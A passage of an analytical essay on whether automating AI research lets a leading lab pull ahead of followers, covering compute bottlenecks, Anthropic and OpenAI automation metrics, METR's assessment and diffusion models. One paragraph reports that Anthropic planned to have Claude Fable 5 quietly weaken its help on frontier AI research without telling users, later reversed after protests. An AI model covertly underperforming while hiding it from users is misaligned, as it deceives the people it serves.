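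That conclusion depends heavily on *r*. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is that the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to 50-fold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research inputs triple, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, which the 9% figure would exceed. If the staff were really working only twice as fast, the figure would be about 4%, below both thresholds. The inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower *r*. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

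Returns to extra AI labour may also diminish faster than returns to extra human labour. METR set AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought almost no further speed-up. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. If the same holds for research on frontier models, a leader that runs ten times as many copies of its model will gain far less than it would by hiring ten times as many people.

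The leader can also spend the revenue from its models on more chips and data, which lead to better models and more revenue. When Cunningham and colleagues include this loop, the condition for acceleration becomes easier to meet, although they expect the wider economic effects to work more slowly than the software loop. If export controls keep a follower from buying advanced chips, it can't fully use the revenue loop, however much it earns.

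### Experiments need chips

In *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, Davidson called limited computing power "the strongest objection" to a runaway software loop. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the training-data company Mechanize, argued in the same article that automating research effort would be useful but would not by itself produce enormous progress. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Epoch AI estimated that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work, and 10% to the final training of its released models.

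Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a formula in which *E* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, both set to 1 at today's level:

research pace = (½ × *E*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The halves give the two inputs equal weight. If *ρ* is negative, a developer needs both inputs. As *L* grows without limit and *E* stays at 1, the *L* term vanishes and the pace levels off at 2^(−1/*ρ*). That limit is 32 times today's pace if *ρ* is −0.2, four times if *ρ* is −0.5, and twice if *ρ* is −1. The limit of 32 is close to the figure of about 30 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which discusses this argument.

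A limit of 30 would rule out endless acceleration but still allow a multiplier far higher than the 3 that lengthened the lag in the example above, while a limit of two would rule out even 3. The case for a growing lead therefore depends on how much the need for experiments slows research, which nobody has measured well.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first attempt to estimate how easily labour can replace chips in frontier AI research. Labour could replace chips quite easily in one of their models, but hardly at all in the other, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on frontier models. If the second model is right, extra AI researchers would add little without more chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill think the whole debate rests on data and assumptions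 that are less reliable than most people realise.

### Discoveries that pay off only at scale

In his Epoch AI essay, Ho raises the further problem that a better design can save more computation as training runs get larger. One team compared the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same performance in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend held up to 10²³ calculations, it would need more than 20,000 times less, with most of the saving coming from two changes in method.

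Much of the apparent progress in software may therefore have come from a few old discoveries that became more useful as developers trained bigger models. If so, earlier estimates of *r* count gains from chips as gains from research, and a developer with a fixed supply of chips would improve much more slowly. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations, so the figure of 20,000 depends on extrapolating the trend across five more powers of ten. Ho finds the evidence suggestive but far from conclusive.

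Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, with *T* standing for training computation:

ability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips, so a leader could automate all of its research and still make no progress.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch errors before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They might need fewer large experiments too, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas that look good at small scale don't at large scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms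 advance capabilities*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, treats whether small-scale results carry over as one of the main points in dispute, since small experiments can't replace large ones if they don't.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more chips every year and looked for methods that would use them. With a fixed supply, they would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Ho doubts that many large gains of this kind remain, since researchers would probably have found them by now. He is less doubtful about gains from training data, which may account for much of recent progress. Automated researchers might be able to build better practice environments without much larger training runs.

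If each new generation of models needs months of training, automated researchers will also have to wait for it. Eth and Davidson suggest that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. After a 30-fold gain, it could cut a two-month training run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a stronger model. They expect training time to delay a software explosion more than prevent one. Ho is more skeptical of an explosion. He expects AI to speed up research, but gives only about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency in a year.

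A shortage of chips would hold the leader back, but it could hold the follower back more. Suppose the follower copies nothing and has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the chips for experiments. With *ρ* at −0.2, the formula gives it a research pace of about 28% of the leader's. If both then get unlimited AI labour, only their chips limit them, and the follower's pace drops to 10% of the leader's. Its lag would grow even if its AI researchers were as good as the leader's.

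## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Automation lengthens a lead only if it makes the leader's research much faster. No company can directly measure how much AI speeds up its own research, because it would have to know how much progress the same researchers would have made without AI. Companies instead publish counts of things like lines of code, running agents and finished tasks.

### Counting code

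By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Writing code is only part of research. If AI makes one part of a job faster, then

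overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *g*)

where *s* is the share of time that part used to take and *g* is how many times faster it has become. Suppose a researcher used to spend 30% of her week writing code, and AI now does that eight times as fast. She gets through her work about 1.36 times as fast. If the code took no time at all, she would still be only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% of her week hasn't changed.

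Anthropic has run into this limit, which programmers call Amdahl's law. Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If the researcher used to spend a tenth of her week on review and the extra code triples that time, her overall gain falls to about 7%.

People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. One reader questioned why the estimate was so low, since the post counted only code committed to company repositories.

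The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey is not a more reliable measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### Work that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed the index for the public to track over time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which comes from Epoch AI. At level 0, people work without AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI finds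 a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human help.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work reached level 5. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, instead gives the starting point as 1% in March.

Anthropic used its own models to grade the work from Slack messages and other internal records, and those models may overrate Claude's part in it. Even if the index is accurate, research could have sped up by very different amounts. Suppose the percentages refer to the time each kind of work used to take, the 26% that Claude leads now takes no time, and the last 10% takes as long as before. Research is then about 1.6 times as fast overall if the 64% on which Claude collaborates goes 1.2 times as fast, and about 2.4 times as fast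 if that work goes twice as fast. Both figures would be lower if researchers also spend part of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. But an agent can run for eight hours and achieve very little, so the ratio mainly measures how heavily OpenAI uses agents.

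OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction, but an agent that usually needs help with a day's work is some way from working alone for several days. The technology writer Ramez Naam, who asked that month where the "intelligence explosion" was, read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat.

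OpenAI doesn't claim that its research has sped up as much as its use of agents has grown. It expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the work that is hardest to automate, and says computing power may become a more important limit. Agents still do very little high-level planning, and people set the research priorities.

An episode in August suggests that chips are already scarce. OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to training other models. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for those chips, as one would expect if chips rather than ideas were limiting their work.

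### Agents that work alone

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could complete a research project by itself. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was how language models take on personas and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

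For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, rented chips and full web access. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all of the engineering. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. The researchers helped only by repairing a bug in the software that ran the agents, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

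The agents failed because of poor research judgement. The one working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few possible warning signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but over about 15 rounds of revision the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

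When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways. But two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which the team plans to test.

Agents have done better when a computer can score the result. In some experiments they beat human experts at making small language models train faster and at using a weak model to train a stronger one. A few AI-written papers have also passed peer review, but Kirgis and colleagues give this little weight. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and publicise only the ones that get in.

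### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its September system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. But it did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR then made the most thorough outside check so far. It examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October, interviewed employees, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast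 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

The finding is compatible with the system card. If AI caused 60% of a doubling in pace, for example, then AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level, close to the card's estimate and short of a doubling.

METR's figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from more chips. If chips and algorithms each supplied half of it beforehand, and AI speeds up only the algorithms, then

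research multiplier = 1 + 2 × share of the acceleration due to AI × (overall pace − 1)

| Overall pace compared with before | Share of the acceleration due to AI | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | half | 1.3 |
| 2 times | half | 2 |
| 2 times | all | 3 |
| 3 times | all | 5 |

METR's central estimate therefore implies a multiplier of about 2 to 3, and its full range is from barely noticeable to 5. Researchers were already using some AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI would give somewhat higher multipliers.

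That is more than many specialists expected. According to thezvi, METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not among the report's investigators, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's safety policy.

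Outsiders can check very little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion too. The removed material may contain the best evidence anyone has gathered on whether experiments are holding automated research back, which matters a great deal for the argument over chips. METR also reported disagreements within its team about how to interpret the data.

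ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, and he promised the company's own analysis within weeks. He defended the cuts partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, followers are not yet doing everything Anthropic does.

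The estimated speed-up also depends on whether Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. Based on its public models alone, thezvi writes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. With the unreleased models included, the speed-up is about 1.9 times.

METR's doubling and the rejected conference papers can both be right, because Kirgis and colleagues took people out of the project, while Anthropic's researchers still choose the questions and decide when to abandon an approach. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a score that a computer can check. If most of it is improving such scores, agents with poor judgement can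 still speed it up a great deal.

METR's doubling measures progress on well-specified tasks, which agents do best and for which developers can most easily build training exercises. Progress on tasks without a clear right answer may have accelerated less, which would make the advantage narrower than the headline figure suggests.

### What followers have announced

Chinese developers plan to automate their research as well. A Chinese road map for recursive self-improvement appeared in September 2026, MiniMax describes some of its work as "self-evolution", and Zhipu AI is funding a system meant to train itself. These are plans and companies' own descriptions, and they don't establish how much AI has sped up research.

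None of the outside tests described above covered a Chinese developer. Even for American companies, public evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, as Toner and colleagues point out. A follower that had already doubled its pace might have good reason not to disclose it.

Followers could fall behind in automation because their models are weaker. Chinese models in August were roughly as good as the leaders' models had been in February, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. If a follower had used its own models in the same way, AI would have led almost none of its research in August, compared with 26% at Anthropic. This would widen the gap between them, but the follower would still be about six months behind. The difference may be much smaller in practice, because automated research relies heavily on coding, where followers are closer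 to the leaders.

The cost of running agents is another obstacle. The median OpenAI researcher now uses more than $600 worth of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about what Ho says DeepSeek pays a junior researcher in a year. The heaviest users would cost at least $1.75 million each. A follower that runs its own model pays much less than customer prices, but it still needs the chips. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform. A company with a tenth as many chips for agents could run only about 3,000 of the same kind.

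### Signs of a growing advantage

A rising multiplier at the leader can't show a growing lead by itself, because the lag also depends on the follower's speed:

monthly growth in the lag = 1 − (follower's pace now ÷ leader's pace when it was at the same level)

Suppose the leader was improving at twice the old pace when its models were as good as the follower's are today. If the follower now improves at only 1.5 times the old pace, the lag grows by a quarter of a month every month, or three months a year. If the leader had instead been improving at 2.6 times the old pace at that stage, the lag would grow by at least five months a year. If the leader's advantage grew with each generation of models, the ratio of the follower's pace to the leader's pace at the same stage would keep falling.

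Calculating the ratio would require comparable measurements from both developers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose several that companies could report, including the share of research spending that goes on equipment and computing power rather than people. If AI were replacing researchers faster at the leader, that share should rise faster there. But a follower that can't buy enough chips would also have a lower share, so a gap between the two wouldn't by itself show that the leader had automated more.

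In the meantime, the lag offers a rough check. Suppose Chinese developers were six months behind in October 2025, and the leader's pace then doubled while theirs did not change. A year later, they would be six months of ordinary progress past the leader's October 2025 level. The leader would have reached that point after three months, so the Chinese developers would be nine months behind. Most measurements in late 2026 put the lag at six or seven months.

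With a lag of six and a half months, the same arithmetic implies that the followers improved about 1.4 times as fast as before. They could have sped up by using their own agents, distilling stronger models or spending more on chips, and we can't tell which from the lag. The calculation also assumes that every leading American lab moved at Anthropic's pace, which METR didn't examine.

Judging by public figures, Chinese developers have matched much of the leader's speed-up, but unreleased American models could change that conclusion. If American companies now hold back their best models for two months longer than they did in 2025, the true lag is about eight and a half months. In that case, Chinese developers have improved only about 1.1 times as fast as before and have matched almost none of the speed-up.

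## Whether a leader's discoveries would still reach followers

The Chinese developers' apparent speed-up in 2026 may not have come from automating their own research, because a leader that makes discoveries faster also gives its followers more to copy. If copying keeps pace, automation will widen the gap in ability but leave followers about as many months behind as before, and a rival could still match the leader's newest model by waiting.

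### A follower that learns from the leader

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that improves in two ways. It does its own research, and each month it also picks up a fixed share of whatever the leader has and it lacks:

follower's monthly progress = *a* + *d* × capability gap

Here *a* is what the follower gains from its own research in a month, and *d* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes.

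Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead on some scale and then stops. The follower's own research is worth 0.2 points a month, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap. In the first month the follower gains 1.2 points. By the time it has halved the gap, diffusion brings in only 0.5 points a month, because there is less left to copy. At its opening pace the follower would have caught up in a little over eight months, but it actually takes about 18:

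months to catch a leader that has stopped = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *d*

In this formula, *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops (here 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5), and ln is the natural logarithm. Copying brings the follower close to the leader, but the follower has to cover the remaining gap mostly through its own research.

Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The figures are consistent only if the follower gets most of its progress from the leader, since a follower that relied on its own research would close a six-month gap in about six months. In the full model, where in-house research speeds up as chips and models improve, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the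 start and closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates of what any country can do. The 81% is especially uncertain because it depends on the 12-month figure, which nobody has observed, since no leader has ever stopped. The 81% also depends on the lag. If speeds are constant and the catch-up time stays at 12 months, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress when the lag is four months and 58% when it is eight months.

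Gan also seems to underestimate how much research a follower would do itself. Gan's follower does only as much research as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce, but the Institute for Progress's estimate of a sixteenfold American advantage would give Chinese developers about 6%. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would do its own research a quarter as fast as a leader with equally good models. It would still need diffusion for about 65% of its progress to stay six months behind, but that is less than Gan's follower needs.

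### Why the lag has a limit

The follower never overtakes a leader that improves at least as fast as the follower would by its own research alone. As the gap widens, diffusion brings in more each month, until the follower moves as fast as the leader and the gap stops growing. Gan shows that this happens when the gap reaches (*v* − *a*) ÷ *d*, where *v* is the leader's monthly progress. He doesn't convert this into months, but dividing by *v* does so:

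lag = (1 − *a* ÷ *v*) ÷ *d*

Gan measures ability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it outperforms human scientists in every field. At the start of his scenario, *v* is 0.0123, *a* is 0.0016 and *d* is 0.106. If those speeds stayed constant, the lag would settle at about 8.2 months. The lag starts at only six months because the leader has been accelerating and the gap hasn't yet settled.

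If the leader then doubled its pace, the gap would roughly double, from 0.10 to 0.22, but the lag would rise only to 8.8 months. However fast the leader went, the lag could not exceed 1 ÷ *d*, or about 9.4 months.

The limit exists because *d* sets how long a discovery takes to spread, and a leader that makes twice as many discoveries doesn't slow the spread of any of them. When *d* is 10.6% a month, half the value of any discovery reaches the follower within six and a half months, and the average delay is 9.4 months.

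Halving *d* has a much larger effect than doubling the leader's speed, which adds less than a month to the lag. If diffusion closed only 5.3% of the gap each month, the lag would eventually settle at 16.4 months instead of 8.2, and the limit would be 18.9 months. A year after diffusion halved, the lag would have grown to only about 12 months.

Halving the diffusion of the leader's discoveries matters less if the leader stops advancing. Gan finds that it then lengthens catch-up only from 12 months to 14.9, because the follower's own research eventually closes the gap. Slowing that research by a quarter lengthens catch-up to 13.5 months.

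Continued acceleration doesn't remove the limit either. Suppose the leader's pace doubles every six months and the follower does no research of its own. With *d* at 0.106, the follower ends up with about 48% of the leader's progress. The leader passed that level only 6.4 months earlier, so the lag is shorter than it would be behind a leader moving at a constant speed. But the gap in progress doubles every six months. A leader whose advantage was compounding might therefore look no further ahead in time than leaders do today.

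### What the lag in 2026 suggests

Suppose a follower has settled six months behind, and the leader then doubles its pace while the follower's own research goes no faster. For a settled follower, *d* equals diffusion's share of its progress divided by the lag, so if half its progress comes from diffusion, diffusion closes 8.3% of the gap each month.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Share of the gap closed each month | Lag a year after the leader doubles its pace | Where the lag settles | Limit at any speed |
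|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.0 months | Keeps growing | None |
| 20% | 3.3% | 7.9 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 50% | 8.3% | 6.8 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 65% | 10.8% | 6.4 months | 7.6 months | 9.2 months |
| 81% | 13.5% | 6.0 months | 6.7 months | 7.4 months |

If the American leaders doubled their pace in October 2025, the lag of six or seven months that most testers measured in late 2026 would be consistent with Chinese developers getting at least half of their progress from diffusion. In that case, automation alone would probably never put them more than a year behind. But if American companies now hold back their best models for longer and the true lag is about eight and a half months, diffusion would supply only about a tenth of Chinese progress, and the lag could eventually reach several years.

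We can't choose between these cases without knowing how much the followers' own research has sped up. If their own agents have helped them, they would need less diffusion to keep the same lag. The difference would also take time to show, because a year after the speed-up, the lag in the table differs by only three months between a follower that copies nothing and one that copies almost everything.

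### Whether followers could absorb more

The limit on the lag depends on Gan's assumption that diffusion closes the same share of the gap each month. Under that assumption, if the gap grows tenfold, the follower has to absorb ten times as much each month, even though testing and adapting each method takes staff and chips.

Suppose instead that followers can absorb discoveries only up to some maximum rate. At Gan's starting speeds, the follower would settle at a gap where diffusion brings in 0.0107 a month. If it could absorb at most twice that, its total progress could never exceed 0.023 a month. If the leader then tripled its pace to 0.037, the lag would grow by about four and a half months a year, without limit. A lead can therefore compound despite diffusion only if followers reach such a maximum.

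If followers stopped benefiting from a leader's discoveries, the most likely cause would be a shortage of chips. Some discoveries save more computation in larger training runs, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could learn exactly how a new method works and still gain much less from it. If automated research let a leader improve its methods every few weeks, a follower that needs three months to train a model would be using outdated methods.

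But the followers' own AI could help them absorb more, because copying has a known target. If a leader reports that a method halves the cost of training, a follower's agents can try different versions until a computer confirms the same saving. Agents have done best at this kind of work and worst at deciding what to investigate, so at their present ability they may speed up copying more than discovery. Automation would then raise *d* as well as *v*, and by the arithmetic above the change in *d* would matter more.

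But before its agents can copy a discovery, a follower needs at least a hint of the method, or a released model whose performance shows that a better method exists.

### What leaders could keep to themselves

Automation could reduce the hints followers get about a leader's discoveries. Today a discovery spreads partly because the people who made it talk to friends at other companies and change jobs. If agents do most of the work, a company can make more discoveries without more people knowing about them. The people who supervise the agents may also not understand every improvement well enough to reproduce it elsewhere. However, a thief could still copy the agents' code and records.

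A leader could also publish less and release its best models later. Epoch AI's essay on followers notes that leading companies could limit their most powerful models to internal use or selected customers, which would make distillation harder. In Gan's equation, if nothing leaked before a model's release, each month of delay would add a month to the lag. With the starting speeds above, a two-month delay would make the lag settle at 10.2 months instead of 8.2. Since some discoveries do leak before release, the real effect would be smaller.

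*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game theory paper on rival AI firms, includes a similar delay. Rivals can observe a firm's internal progress only after some time, and a longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead before they can respond. The paper treats this as a problem for agreements to slow down, because it makes breaking them more attractive. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that automated research could widen the gap between a company's internal models and those available to the public, which could give the company a great deal of economic power.

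A leader that keeps a model in house gives up the revenue from selling it, and its secrecy delays followers only until another leading company releases an equivalent. If one company holds a model back for six months, but a competitor two months behind releases its own equivalent as soon as it has one, followers can learn from the competitor's model, and the first company gains about two months instead of six. While several companies are close to the front, *d* depends mostly on the one that shares most.

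Governments could raise or lower *d*. IFP recommends that American agencies and Congress help companies counter distillation, and that they develop security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. But some proposals for slowing AI development would help followers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. AI Futures Project expects that companies would then release models to the public before using them for their own research. A Chinese developer, which the American rule wouldn't bind, could then use an American model for research before the company that built it could.

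The same proposals would require companies to use a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps a quarter, for safety research and to publish the code and results. Publication would discourage companies from secretly using those chips to build stronger models, because they would pay the full cost of any such discovery and share its benefits with every competitor. Any discovery they did make this way would also reach followers immediately.

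The AI Futures Project still argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. Gan's equation also implies this, because the gap shrinks as the leader slows, and the follower gains less from a smaller gap. If Gan is right that diffusion supplies 81% of a follower's progress, an American halt would end most of a Chinese developer's progress within a couple of years, but it would have little effect if diffusion supplies only a tenth.

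### Using the leader's newest model to build the next one

A simpler objection to a compounding lead is that followers can use the leader's models too. Suppose model A helps its maker build B, and B helps build C. Once the maker releases C, a follower can use it to build D without having paid for the research behind B or C, and could even finish D first. On this view, recursive self-improvement gives the leader no lasting advantage, because the leader sells access to every improved model.

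The leader normally has some advantage, since it can use C before anyone else. If it used C for three months before releasing it, and the follower then worked equally fast, the follower would finish D three months after the leader. In practice the follower would work more slowly, because it has fewer chips and doesn't know the methods behind B and C. A model can help with research without containing a description of how it was trained. The follower would have to work out how to match C before it could improve on it, though C could help it do this faster.

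The price of a leader's model wouldn't stop a large company from using it for AI research. If 500 researchers each used as much model output as the median OpenAI researcher, the output would cost about $75 million a year at customer prices. A leader that wanted to prevent this would have to limit how much a customer could buy, refuse to help with AI research, or not sell the model.

Anthropic has tried the last two. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of the same technology with stricter safeguards. These safeguards also limited the model's help with building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reported that the restricted work included designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many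 of them. Anthropic said it did this because recent models could speed up their own development. It already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and said that enforcing the rule this way "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Anthropic first planned to weaken Fable's help without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After two days of protests, including from AI safety researchers who usually defend the company, Anthropic apologised. Fable now openly passes such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

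Because little traffic is affected, a leader can refuse to help with AI research, still sell its model for nearly everything else, and give up much less revenue than if it kept the whole model in house. But much of building a model is ordinary programming, which Fable 5 still does for anyone. Opus 4.8 is also a decent substitute, since it did all the engineering in the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set it. A follower loses the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which might be a few months of progress.

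Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a larger effect, saying that Chinese developers might now find it almost impossible to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). Anthropic has never officially sold Claude in China, but developers there buy access from resellers, sometimes for a tenth of the list price. Resellers can hide who is making a request but can't easily hide its purpose, so the new safeguards are harder to avoid than a ban on Chinese customers. But Chan spoke within days of the release, and the measured lag was still six or seven months at the end of the year. The restriction may have been too recent to affect that measurement, or Chinese developers may have managed well enough with other models.

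Governments can withdraw a model altogether. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page on a software company's site, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June after an American export-control directive and that Anthropic was working to restore it. Anthropic was selling newer versions of Fable by the autumn, so the interruption was temporary.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. He suggested that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could (Fortune, 2026). He was challenging people who want to slow recursive self-improvement, though he doesn't want to slow it himself. Willison (2026) also reproduces his complaint that Anthropic's approach lets the frontier advance and increases the imbalance of power. Supporters of a durable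 lead want something close to the effect he describes. In Gan's terms, Howard's rule would lower *v* and raise *d*, and Anthropic's does the opposite.

If Anthropic alone restricts research help, a follower can buy it from another leading company. The restriction also can't affect models followers already have, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### Progress that comes from outside the leader

Diffusion also helps the leader. The calculations of runaway growth in earlier sections treat a company's progress as its own work, but companies also use methods from competitors, universities and open-source projects. If only one company automates its research, the outside contributions keep arriving at the old speed:

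overall speed-up = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the share of the company's algorithmic progress that it makes itself, and *m* is how much automation speeds up that share. If a company makes 30% of its progress itself and automation makes that share 15 times as fast, its overall speed-up is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 = 5.2. If it makes 80% itself, the overall speed-up is 12.2.

Frontier companies together probably make most algorithmic progress, but nobody knows how much any one of them depends on the others. A leader far enough ahead to automate research alone may already make most of its own progress. If its competitors are close enough to contribute a lot, they will probably automate at about the same time, and their contributions will speed up too. A leader with enough money could also buy its competitors' chips and use them for its own research.

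Even a 5.2-fold speed-up, which would raise *v* from 0.0123 to 0.064, would increase the lag in Gan's equation only slightly, from about 8.2 months to 9.2 once it settled. But the gap would grow from 0.10 to 0.59, nearly three-fifths of the distance between automating machine-learning engineering and outperforming human scientists in every field. A follower might then be able to automate programming while the leader's models were well on the way to doing everything scientists do.

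Automation also reduces what the leader loses by keeping its discoveries secret. A company that makes 30% of its own progress before automating would lose the other 70% if it stopped exchanging ideas with the rest of the field. Once its own work goes 15 times as fast, its total pace is 5.2 times the original, and outside contributions supply only 0.7 of that, or about 13%. A leader has some reason to stay open, since three developers in Burtsev's simulations progressed faster by sharing, but that reason weakens if the leader can do most of the research itself.

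## Whether the lead would last

A leader that did most AI research itself and kept the results secret could get far ahead. But it would also be the first to run out of improvements to find, and followers would then gain on it quickly.

### Running out of improvements

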